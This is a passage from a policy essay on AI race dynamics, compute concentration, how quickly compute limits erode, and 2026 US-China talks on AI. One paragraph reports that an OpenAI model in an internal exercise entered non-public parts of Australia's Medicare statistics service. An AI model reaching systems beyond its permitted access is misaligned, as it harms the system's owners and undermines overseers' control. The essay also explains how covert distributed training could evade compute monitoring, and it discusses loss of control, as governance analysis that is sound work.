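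The actors in the model cannot make agreements, so it measures how dangerous a race is without one, not how easy one would be to reach. Its payoffs still suggest who would want one. Suppose two bitter rivals know who is ahead and consider a pact to take every precaution. The leader gains because it will win safely. The follower gets nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster, so it has no reason to sign unless the leader offers it something. If neither knew who was ahead, both would have reason to sign any pact that made the race safer. A deal may therefore be easier to reach before the ranking becomes clear, or if it guarantees the loser a share of the benefits.

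### When only two rivals are left

States that worry about relative gains judge a deal by how much they gain compared with their rivals. They may reject a deal that helps both sides if it helps a rival more. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two.

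For example, suppose a deal is worth 3 to one state and 4 to its only rival. If the first state cares only about its position relative to its rival, it loses 1 by signing and will refuse. If there are instead five states, and the deal is worth 4 to one of them and 3 to each of the others, a state that gains 3 has four rivals whose average gain is 3.25, so it loses only 0.25. It would sign if it cared even modestly about the benefits themselves.

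The main reason to doubt that fewer actors always make agreement easier is the two-state case, and the United States and China are close to it. With no third power of similar strength, each government would count the other's gain as its own loss, and almost any limit on AI would change the balance between them. If both froze development today, American companies would keep their lead. If the limit applied only to the most advanced systems, Chinese companies could catch up while American ones waited.

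Political scientists dispute how far Snidal's result goes. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument that fear of a rival's greater gain often blocks cooperation. In Robert Powell's model, from *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, this fear depends on the constraints states face, not on fixed preferences. If so, it should be strong wherever one side could use its gain against the other, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make that possible.

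Restraint also differs from the deals that benefit most from a larger group, such as trade agreements. When two of five countries open their markets to each other, both may gain on the other three, which makes it easier for them to accept an uneven split of the gains. But if two of five AI powers hold back, both lose ground to the rest. Adding powers to the race would therefore ease the rivalry between Washington and Beijing only if the newcomers also joined the agreement, which would then face all the difficulties of a large group.

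Cutting the number of parties from fifty to five is very likely to make agreement easier. Cutting it from five to two helps with bargaining and monitoring, but the two that remain may be the ones that distrust each other most. Such a pair can still agree, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 missile treaty.

### How many frontier actors there are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model, which allows a rough count of the companies near the frontier. In May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Three Chinese companies followed, Moonshot with 152 and Alibaba and Z.ai with 150 each. Epoch AI found that 8 points corresponded to about four months of progress, so the other six companies were within roughly five months of OpenAI.

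Other companies are not far behind. The same table includes a 2025 model from xAI, 12 points below the leader. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) mentions models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among those that Moonshot's new model overtook in October. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Amazon had the best American open-weight model in December.

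| Whom one counts | Parties | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that have led the index since 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| Countries with a company within 10 points of the leader | 2 | 1 |
| Companies within 5 points | 4 | 6 |
| Companies within 10 points | 7 | 21 |
| Those seven plus Amazon, DeepSeek, xAI and Xiaomi | 11 | 55 |

Premise 1 holds for now by all of these counts, since even eleven companies are few enough to meet in one room. Counting by country understates the activity within each one. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's latest AI Index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one.

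Which actors to count depends on who would sign. Four American companies could make a pact without a treaty, and some of their leaders might be willing. IFP notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace of development. But the pact would not cover Moonshot, Alibaba and other developers.

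A pact between Washington and Beijing would cover nearly everyone with only two parties. But those two have the worst relative-gains problem of any pair, and each government would also have to control its own companies. Oye warns that arms suppliers and defense planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in return for a rival's concession. AI companies with billions invested in data centers would have similar reasons to resist. A two-party treaty would not remove the problem of many companies, but it would move it inside each country, where a government can at least pass laws.

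Neither way of counting gives a group that is both small and friendly. The leading Western companies come closest, and they are the group Altman and other hopeful writers tend to have in mind. But a pact among them alone would last only as long as their lead.

### How far behind the others are

Estimates of that lead differ by source and measure. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the group's estimates, and another page compares Chinese with American models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, and in July it reported on the gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.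 Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, gives a longer-range judgment in *What comes next with open models*.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, which is Chinese, with closed models | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model with closed models | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | 4 |
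| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese with American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight with closed models, public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight with closed models, private questions | 8 to 10 |
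| Interconnects | Open-weight with closed models, over their whole history | 6 to 18 |

Most of the recent figures are between three and eight months. The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are different quantities, but they overlap a good deal because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Part of the spread comes from what the tests measure. Open-weight models do better on broad indexes than on tests of cyberattack skills, which matter more to a government worried about security. They also do better when the questions are public, probably because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. The figure from private questions is therefore probably closer to how the models do on unfamiliar work.

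Release timing also affects the measured gap, because scores rise in jumps when new models come out. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. Measuring from the leader that scored just above it makes the gap look too short, and measuring from the one just below makes it look too long. Fitting a smooth line through the data avoids both errors. Raschka uses the model above, so his figures are probably a little low. They also grow by a day every day until a new open-weight model appears. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3.

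The choice of index can even change who seems to be ahead. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On Raschka's index, from the same firm, Kimi had only matched Fable 5.1. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes that index's tests between versions, so new models may not explain the whole change.

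Comparisons over several years are also difficult because current models all do well on the tests that separated the models of 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore uses different tests for each period and sets the best result of the time at 100. On that scale, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 40 against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while at the end of 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Open-weight models clearly got much closer in those years, but the trend since then is less clear. Epoch AI's overall estimate of the gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

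None of these figures shows exactly how long American companies could hold back alone. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer. Followers also learn from the leader, partly by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If the leader stopped, followers would have less to copy and might need longer than the current lag to catch up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

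A gap of about six months allows time for a short pause but very little for a treaty. It is still a large gap in capability. At METR's latest doubling time, a model seven months behind would have a time horizon only about a quarter as long. The American companies could therefore begin a pact without China, and diplomats would have some months to bring China in before the pact became much harder to keep.

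### Would merging projects help?

Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. Davidson and Hadshar examined the most discussed version of this idea, in which Western governments combine their companies' work into a single AGI project. They expect this to reduce domestic racing, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain companies even if they stayed separate. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

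Merging the Western projects into one could help or hurt the West in its race with China. A single project would have all the Western chips, so it might build a longer lead and be able to pause later. But it might also be slow and bureaucratic, and China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had presented the project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, though they are very unsure.

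In the race model, merging teams can lose most of its benefit if it makes the remaining rivals more hostile. When capabilities are public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45% chance of disaster. Merging them into two national projects lowers that chance to 23% if enmity stays at 0.5, but only to 42% if enmity rises to 1.

Negotiators can also make the group smaller by leaving some parties out, but this suits some problems better than others. A country can open its market to one partner and ignore the rest, but an embargo, as Oye points out, fails if even one supplier breaks it. A ban on dangerous AI resembles an embargo in this respect, so anyone able to build the AI must either be in the agreement or be unable to catch up while it lasts.

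IFP recommends ensuring the second by tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment, acting against distillation and protecting model weights from theft. It argues that a longer American lead would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. In the race model, a longer lead does let the leader be more careful, but the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, so measures that doubled both would leave safety unchanged.

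## How concentrated computing power is, and how fast that fades

The second premise is that powerful AI will take large stocks of chips that are easy to see and held by few actors. Concentration is easier to measure than visibility. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same customs data, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

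Other estimates of China's share fall on either side of that 10%, from about 5% to 15%. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Epoch AI's earlier count of known computing clusters, from May 2025, put China's share at 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes a rise to 15% by 2031. All of these estimates could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

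Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI notes that these figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow.

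Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has the most, with around a quarter of everything sold since 2022. Oracle, the smallest of the five, still has just over a million H100-equivalents, according to an article on longform.social that uses Epoch AI's counts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from companies like these, so a government that wanted to know how much compute the two developers have could ask a handful of suppliers.

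The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. This shows how far apart the two countries are in building at this scale, though China's biggest possible training run could be more than 7% of the American one because China can link several sites together.

Manufacturing is the most concentrated stage. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Nearly all advanced AI chips also go through packaging plants in Taiwan, which makes customs records a good guide to where the chips end up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks packaging and two other scarce inputs, advanced logic and memory. Huawei is short of good memory chips.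 Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy memory abroad.

Whoever controls the chip factories will control most of the world's compute in the near future. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the stock is always less than a year old. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that sales have grown a little more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock's growth slows to that rate, the share less than a year old will fall to 60%. An agreement that covered new chips from the day they left the factory would soon cover most compute, but not the chips already installed.

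### Shares and amounts

By every share above, compute looks more concentrated than it was two years ago, but the amount outside the biggest companies has also grown. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29%. If the world's stock of compute kept growing at Emberson's rate over those seven quarters, it grew about eightfold, and the part outside the top five grew about sixfold. A developer needs a certain number of chips to train a particular model, whatever fraction of the world's total they make up.

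The number that counts as enough also falls each year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can train a model of a given performance, from a performance effect, in which each actor gets a better model from the same investment. The biggest investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even while older ones spread to everyone else.

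Suppose a leader has enough compute for a training run of 10²⁷ operations and a follower has enough for a tenth of that. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance sixfold each year, and both developers learn them, the follower reaches the leader's old level after about 15 months, though the leader has also advanced by then. More generally, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's compute trails by ln *k* / ln 6 years.

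This formula would put Chinese developers 13 months behind, given the American advantage in computing power of about seven to one. But Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months between 2023 and 2025, so compute shares seem to overstate how far behind the followers are. One likely reason is that distillation and copied methods save followers much of the compute that the leader used to find out what works. Another is that a single training run uses only a small part of either country's chips.

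The leaders stay ahead partly because they keep buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s. Epoch AI warns that the top developers cannot keep growing faster than the world's chip supply. They do not use most AI compute yet, but within a few years they may use so much of it that their growth has to slow to match the growth in supply.

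Under a cap on training, the performance effect no longer gives the leaders new capabilities, but the access effect continues for as long as anyone keeps improving algorithms and chips. If the cap never changes, everyone outside the agreement gradually catches up with those inside it.

### How fast a fixed limit erodes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes *C* operations to train today would take *C*/6ᵗ after *t* years. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that American laws use, and converts each figure into the number of H100s that could complete the training in 100 days.

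| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s for a 100-day run | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 2.6 | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. The table assumes that developers get 40% of that in practice, or 3.5 × 10²¹ operations per chip over 100 days. It assumes each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including power for the server and cooling. With newer chips five times as fast, the chip counts would be a fifth as large.

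The last row shows the level at which a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training. After 2.6 years, a developer with 36 eight-chip servers could match the capability of today's 10²⁶-operation model without breaking that ban.

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the first row of the table, no longer needs one of the giant sites that make AI development conspicuous. It takes 29,000 H100-equivalents, and Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, enough for nearly 600 such runs at once. Oracle's chips alone would be enough for more than 30, and the smuggled chips in China would be enough for more than 20 if one developer had them all. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, each run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter.

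Sixfold a year is an estimate, and the rate for a hidden project could be lower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer secretly using a small cluster would gain less from such techniques than the frontier companies do. If its gain were threefold a year, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take 4.2 years instead of 2.6.

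Automated AI research has the opposite effect. By Cotra's reasoning, algorithms at Anthropic are now improving three times as fast as before. If the old pace was sixfold a year, tripling it would mean 216-fold a year (6 × 6 × 6), and the hundredfold fall would take only about ten months. This is an extreme case, because it applies one company's speed-up in full and assumes that the results reach everybody. But it shows why a limit on compute is much weaker if it doesn't also cover automated research.

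### What it costs to use a model that already exists

The price of running AI has fallen faster than the cost of training it has in these estimates. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one much steeper case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent.

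Estimates of this kind vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier finding that prices fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another that they fall 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a second. These declines reflect smaller models, better chips and competition between sellers, so they are not a substitute for the sixfold figure in the table above.

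Consumer graphics cards do matter after a model's weights are released. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on one trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. People who want a dangerous capability that an open-weight model already has can run it on one card without training anything, so limits on data centers don't affect them. The access effect therefore reaches developers who can afford to train a model first, then far more people who can only run one, and this second group grows suddenly on the day a company publishes the weights.

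### Anthropic's training figures

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed information that outsiders rarely get about how much compute frontier training takes (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that companies pace themselves by a measure of how well a model predicts text. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan explains that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is no longer a good indicator of what a model can do.

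This makes it harder for lawmakers to set compute thresholds that last. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. At sixfold a year, the lower threshold would stay useful for about 15 months longer.

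Kaplan also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. If so, a cap at that size might not slow the leading companies at all. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use it for experiments, for producing artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards its successes. The final run needs less compute largely because the company has already used compute to learn how to train more efficiently.

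The compute used in a single training run is therefore a poor measure of who can reach the frontier. A newcomer with 29,000 H100s could repeat Anthropic's work if it had Anthropic's methods, but it would need far more chips to discover those methods itself. The number of actors stays small in large part because frontier companies keep their methods secret. A theft or a publication can spread those methods overnight, whereas rivals take years to accumulate chips.

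The figures quickly worried supporters of a compute-based agreement. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), called them really bad news in *backslashN's Shortform*, using a policy proposal called Plan A as the example. Under Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic advances because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training fits into much smaller clusters, people with unmonitored clusters could use the published advances too.

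Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. The claim is about "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. He supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the new methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient. Repeating Fable 5.0 would then still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. He expects Anthropic's next, larger model to take around 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are guesses, though he supports them with some detailed reasoning about prices and hardware. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, so the first real test of his estimates will come in 2027.

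Another commenter concluded, more modestly, that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed and that a pause could not last as long. This seems right. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations rather than 10²⁷, any limit on it stops working 15 months sooner. How quickly limits erode depends on how fast algorithms improve. Kaplan's figures don't measure this directly, but his explanation of them suggests that algorithms are improving fast.

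### Training without one large site

A developer that wanted to avoid notice could also spread its chips out. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, so engineers put them in one building with very fast connections. Douillard and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had eight groups of chips each train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. The resulting model was as good as one from ordinary training, and the groups sent each other 500 times less data.

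In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The run used at most 14 machines at a time, with a total of 112 H100s, spread across three continents. It took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 1,700 times as large. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold a year, they alone would let a run the size of INTELLECT-1 match today's 10²⁶-operation runs in a little over four years. It would take less time if people learn to run larger distributed projects, as they probably will.

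Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant machines because many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately, and they only need to send back results and receive an updated model from time to time. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on machines supplied by contributors around the world. Reinforcement learning has also produced some of the biggest recent gains. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

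Large companies already split training across sites, though not to hide it. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centers in 2023. Splitting work between enormous sites doesn't conceal it. The danger to an agreement is that someone could hide a modest run by splitting it into tiny pieces. The 4,800 chips that will be enough in a year could sit in 48 rooms of 100 chips, with each room drawing about 140 kilowatts.

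Such a project loses some efficiency to slow connections, still has to obtain thousands of chips without leaving a trail of purchases, and, with 48 sites, involves many more people who might talk. These problems are inconveniences for a state with its own chip industry or a good smuggling network, but they could be prohibitive for a company. A limit on the size of any one site would encourage developers to split their chips across many sites, so a useful limit has to count all the chips that one developer controls, wherever they are.

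### How long a compute limit stays enforceable

Suppose monitors can reliably find any project that uses more than *N* chips. A dangerous capability that takes *C* operations with today's methods then stays out of reach of hidden projects for

*T* = ln[ *C* / (*N* × 3.5 × 10²¹) ] / ln 6

years. The table gives the result for several values of each, again with H100s, 100-day runs and sixfold yearly gains.

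| Cost of the capability today | Monitors find projects above 10,000 chips | Above 1,000 chips | Above 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 0.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1.9 years | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10²⁸ operations | 3.2 years | 4.4 years | 5.7 years |

The top row roughly describes capabilities that exist now. One of the lower rows probably applies to AI that can do all AI research, which does not exist yet, though nobody knows how much computing power it would take. If the smallest project monitors can find uses somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, a limit on such AI would hold for about two to four and a half years. It would last longer if the agreement also slowed algorithmic research, or if developers kept their methods secret. It could last less than half as long if automated research continued at full speed in the exempt parts of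 the industry.

Whether that is long enough depends on the kind of danger. AI becomes able to help make a biological weapon at a fixed level of capability, and the thousandth group to reach that level is as worrying as the first, possibly more so. A compute limit can only postpone this danger, so governments have to use the delay to prepare defences. A decisive military lead, however, depends on being ahead of everyone else, so an actor that reaches the same capability three years later, when its rivals have something better, doesn't gain one.

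At first, only frontier developers will be able to automate AI research. A hidden cluster of 800 chips might one day train an AI that can do research, but it could run few copies of that AI and test few of their ideas. Davidson's doubt about fast takeoffs, that extra research labour may sit idle without chips for experiments, applies strongly to a project that small. Only the few actors with hundreds of thousands of chips or more could quickly turn automated research into superintelligence. Over the next few years these actors are the greater danger, and a compute limit can constrain them.

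It is therefore better to limit the total compute a developer uses to improve its AI than the size of its largest run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a limit. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and the companies would move chips from improving AI to serving customers and to safety research. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to improve capabilities from 64% to 19%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive takeoff by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short by itself, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. Unlike a cap on run size, a cap on research also slows the erosion itself, because it slows the discovery of better algorithms.

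Premise 2 is strongest on a short timeline, for the reason its supporters give. If AI that can do all AI research arrives in 2027 or 2028, its first builders will almost certainly need large stocks of chips, most of which are held by a few companies. Governments will lose this advantage if they are slow to use it. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 37 H100s running for 100 days in five years.

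## Whether a visible shared danger produces quick agreement

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that all the parties will feel the danger. Fear can lead two governments to an agreement only if both see the same danger and each knows that the other sees it. A government that is privately alarmed may assume that its rival is not, and so expect the rival to keep racing. Two governments may also be openly alarmed by different dangers, if one fears that nobody will be able to control AI and the other fears that its rival will control it first.

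An AI that escaped human control would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, so both countries would gain if everyone slowed down. If a rival won the AI race, only the loser would be threatened, and the obvious defence against that is to go faster. "The risks of AI" can mean either danger, and the same officials often worry about both.

### How much fear it takes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two fears interact. Suppose two powers each either race or hold back, and each one that races adds *r* to the chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. If no disaster happens, a power that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. A power gains *W* = 20 if it wins and loses *V* = 40 if its rival wins. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything.

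With *r* at 10%, a power that races alone expects to gain 18 from winning and lose 10 from disaster. It will therefore race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. This is true for any *r* below about 17%. At somewhat higher values, each power would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be left behind. It then holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

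[ (*V* + *W*)/2 − *r*(100 + *W*) ] / [ (*V* − *W*)/2 ]

| Risk of disaster added by each racer | Trust needed if losing costs 40 | Trust needed if losing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Races whatever the rival does | Races whatever the rival does |
| 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 22.5% | 30% | 65% |
| 25% | None | 50% |

A deal needs less trust when the powers fear disaster more, and more trust when they fear the rival more. The table also shows why each side has to know what the other believes. Suppose both powers put the risk of disaster at 20% and the harm from losing at 40. Each would hold back if it thought the other was at least 60% likely to do the same. But if each believes the other puts the risk at only 10%, it expects the other to race regardless, so both race.

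### The months before the September summit

The year 2026 offers a rough test, because AI became much more alarming and the American and Chinese leaders met three times. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of discussions with China about "guardrails" for AI, according to Daily Pioneer's *Trump Xi Summit 2026 Donald Trump claims fantastic trade deals with China* (2026). Little came of those discussions at the meeting. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says that the new Board of Trade was for less sensitive goods and left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". A contributor to DigiChina's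 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found few deals relevant to technology, but thought it important that the two governments had started building institutions to manage their vulnerabilities to each other. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) was more optimistic about AI, crediting the meeting with helping to move the subject into a more practical framework for talks.

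The summer's warnings came after this. In June, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, employees of frontier companies sent the US government their letter about pacing. By late September, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

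The Medicare incident did little harm, but a model under test had ended up inside a foreign government's system. Anyone worried about loss of control would see this as a small example of it, but a rival government might suspect a deliberate act. If an American model turned up in a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing would have to decide whether a company had lost control of it or Washington had sent it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that a technical event could look like an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for reporting incidents.

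The employees' letter was public, so it was better suited to showing each side what the other could see. Officials in Beijing could read that many people building the most capable AI wanted a way to slow it down, and officials in Washington knew that Beijing could read this. But the letter was evidence of what employees believed, and a Chinese planner would care more about what the American president believed. Neither of the two summits that followed included an announcement of the international effort the employees had asked for.

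### The September summit

On September 14, ten days before Xi arrived at the White House, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of a catastrophe for humanity had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. It advised readers neither to count on a slowdown nor to rule one out. In the TIME article *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks.

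Diplomacy then moved quickly. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the latest round of trade talks had included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Late on September 25, five days after the proposal, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to create the channel and had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

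Trump made clear that he did not want new limits. On the first day of the summit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a joint responsibility to keep it under human control. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump named the Justice Department as the main guardrail and that his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saw "no specific new AI developments" in the meeting.

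Greer's description was harsh given that the channel was new, but the channel's terms did lack detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, although some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

The trade results of the same summit show that the two governments could agree on specifics when they wanted to. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, mentions tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million metric tons of American coal. On AI, the governments set a date only for their next talks. The report also mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which could help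 prevent misunderstandings over AI, ships or aircraft.

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". This difference could become a practical problem, because a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense would need a definition that separates it from ordinary AI, and the American term covers both.

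### What November added

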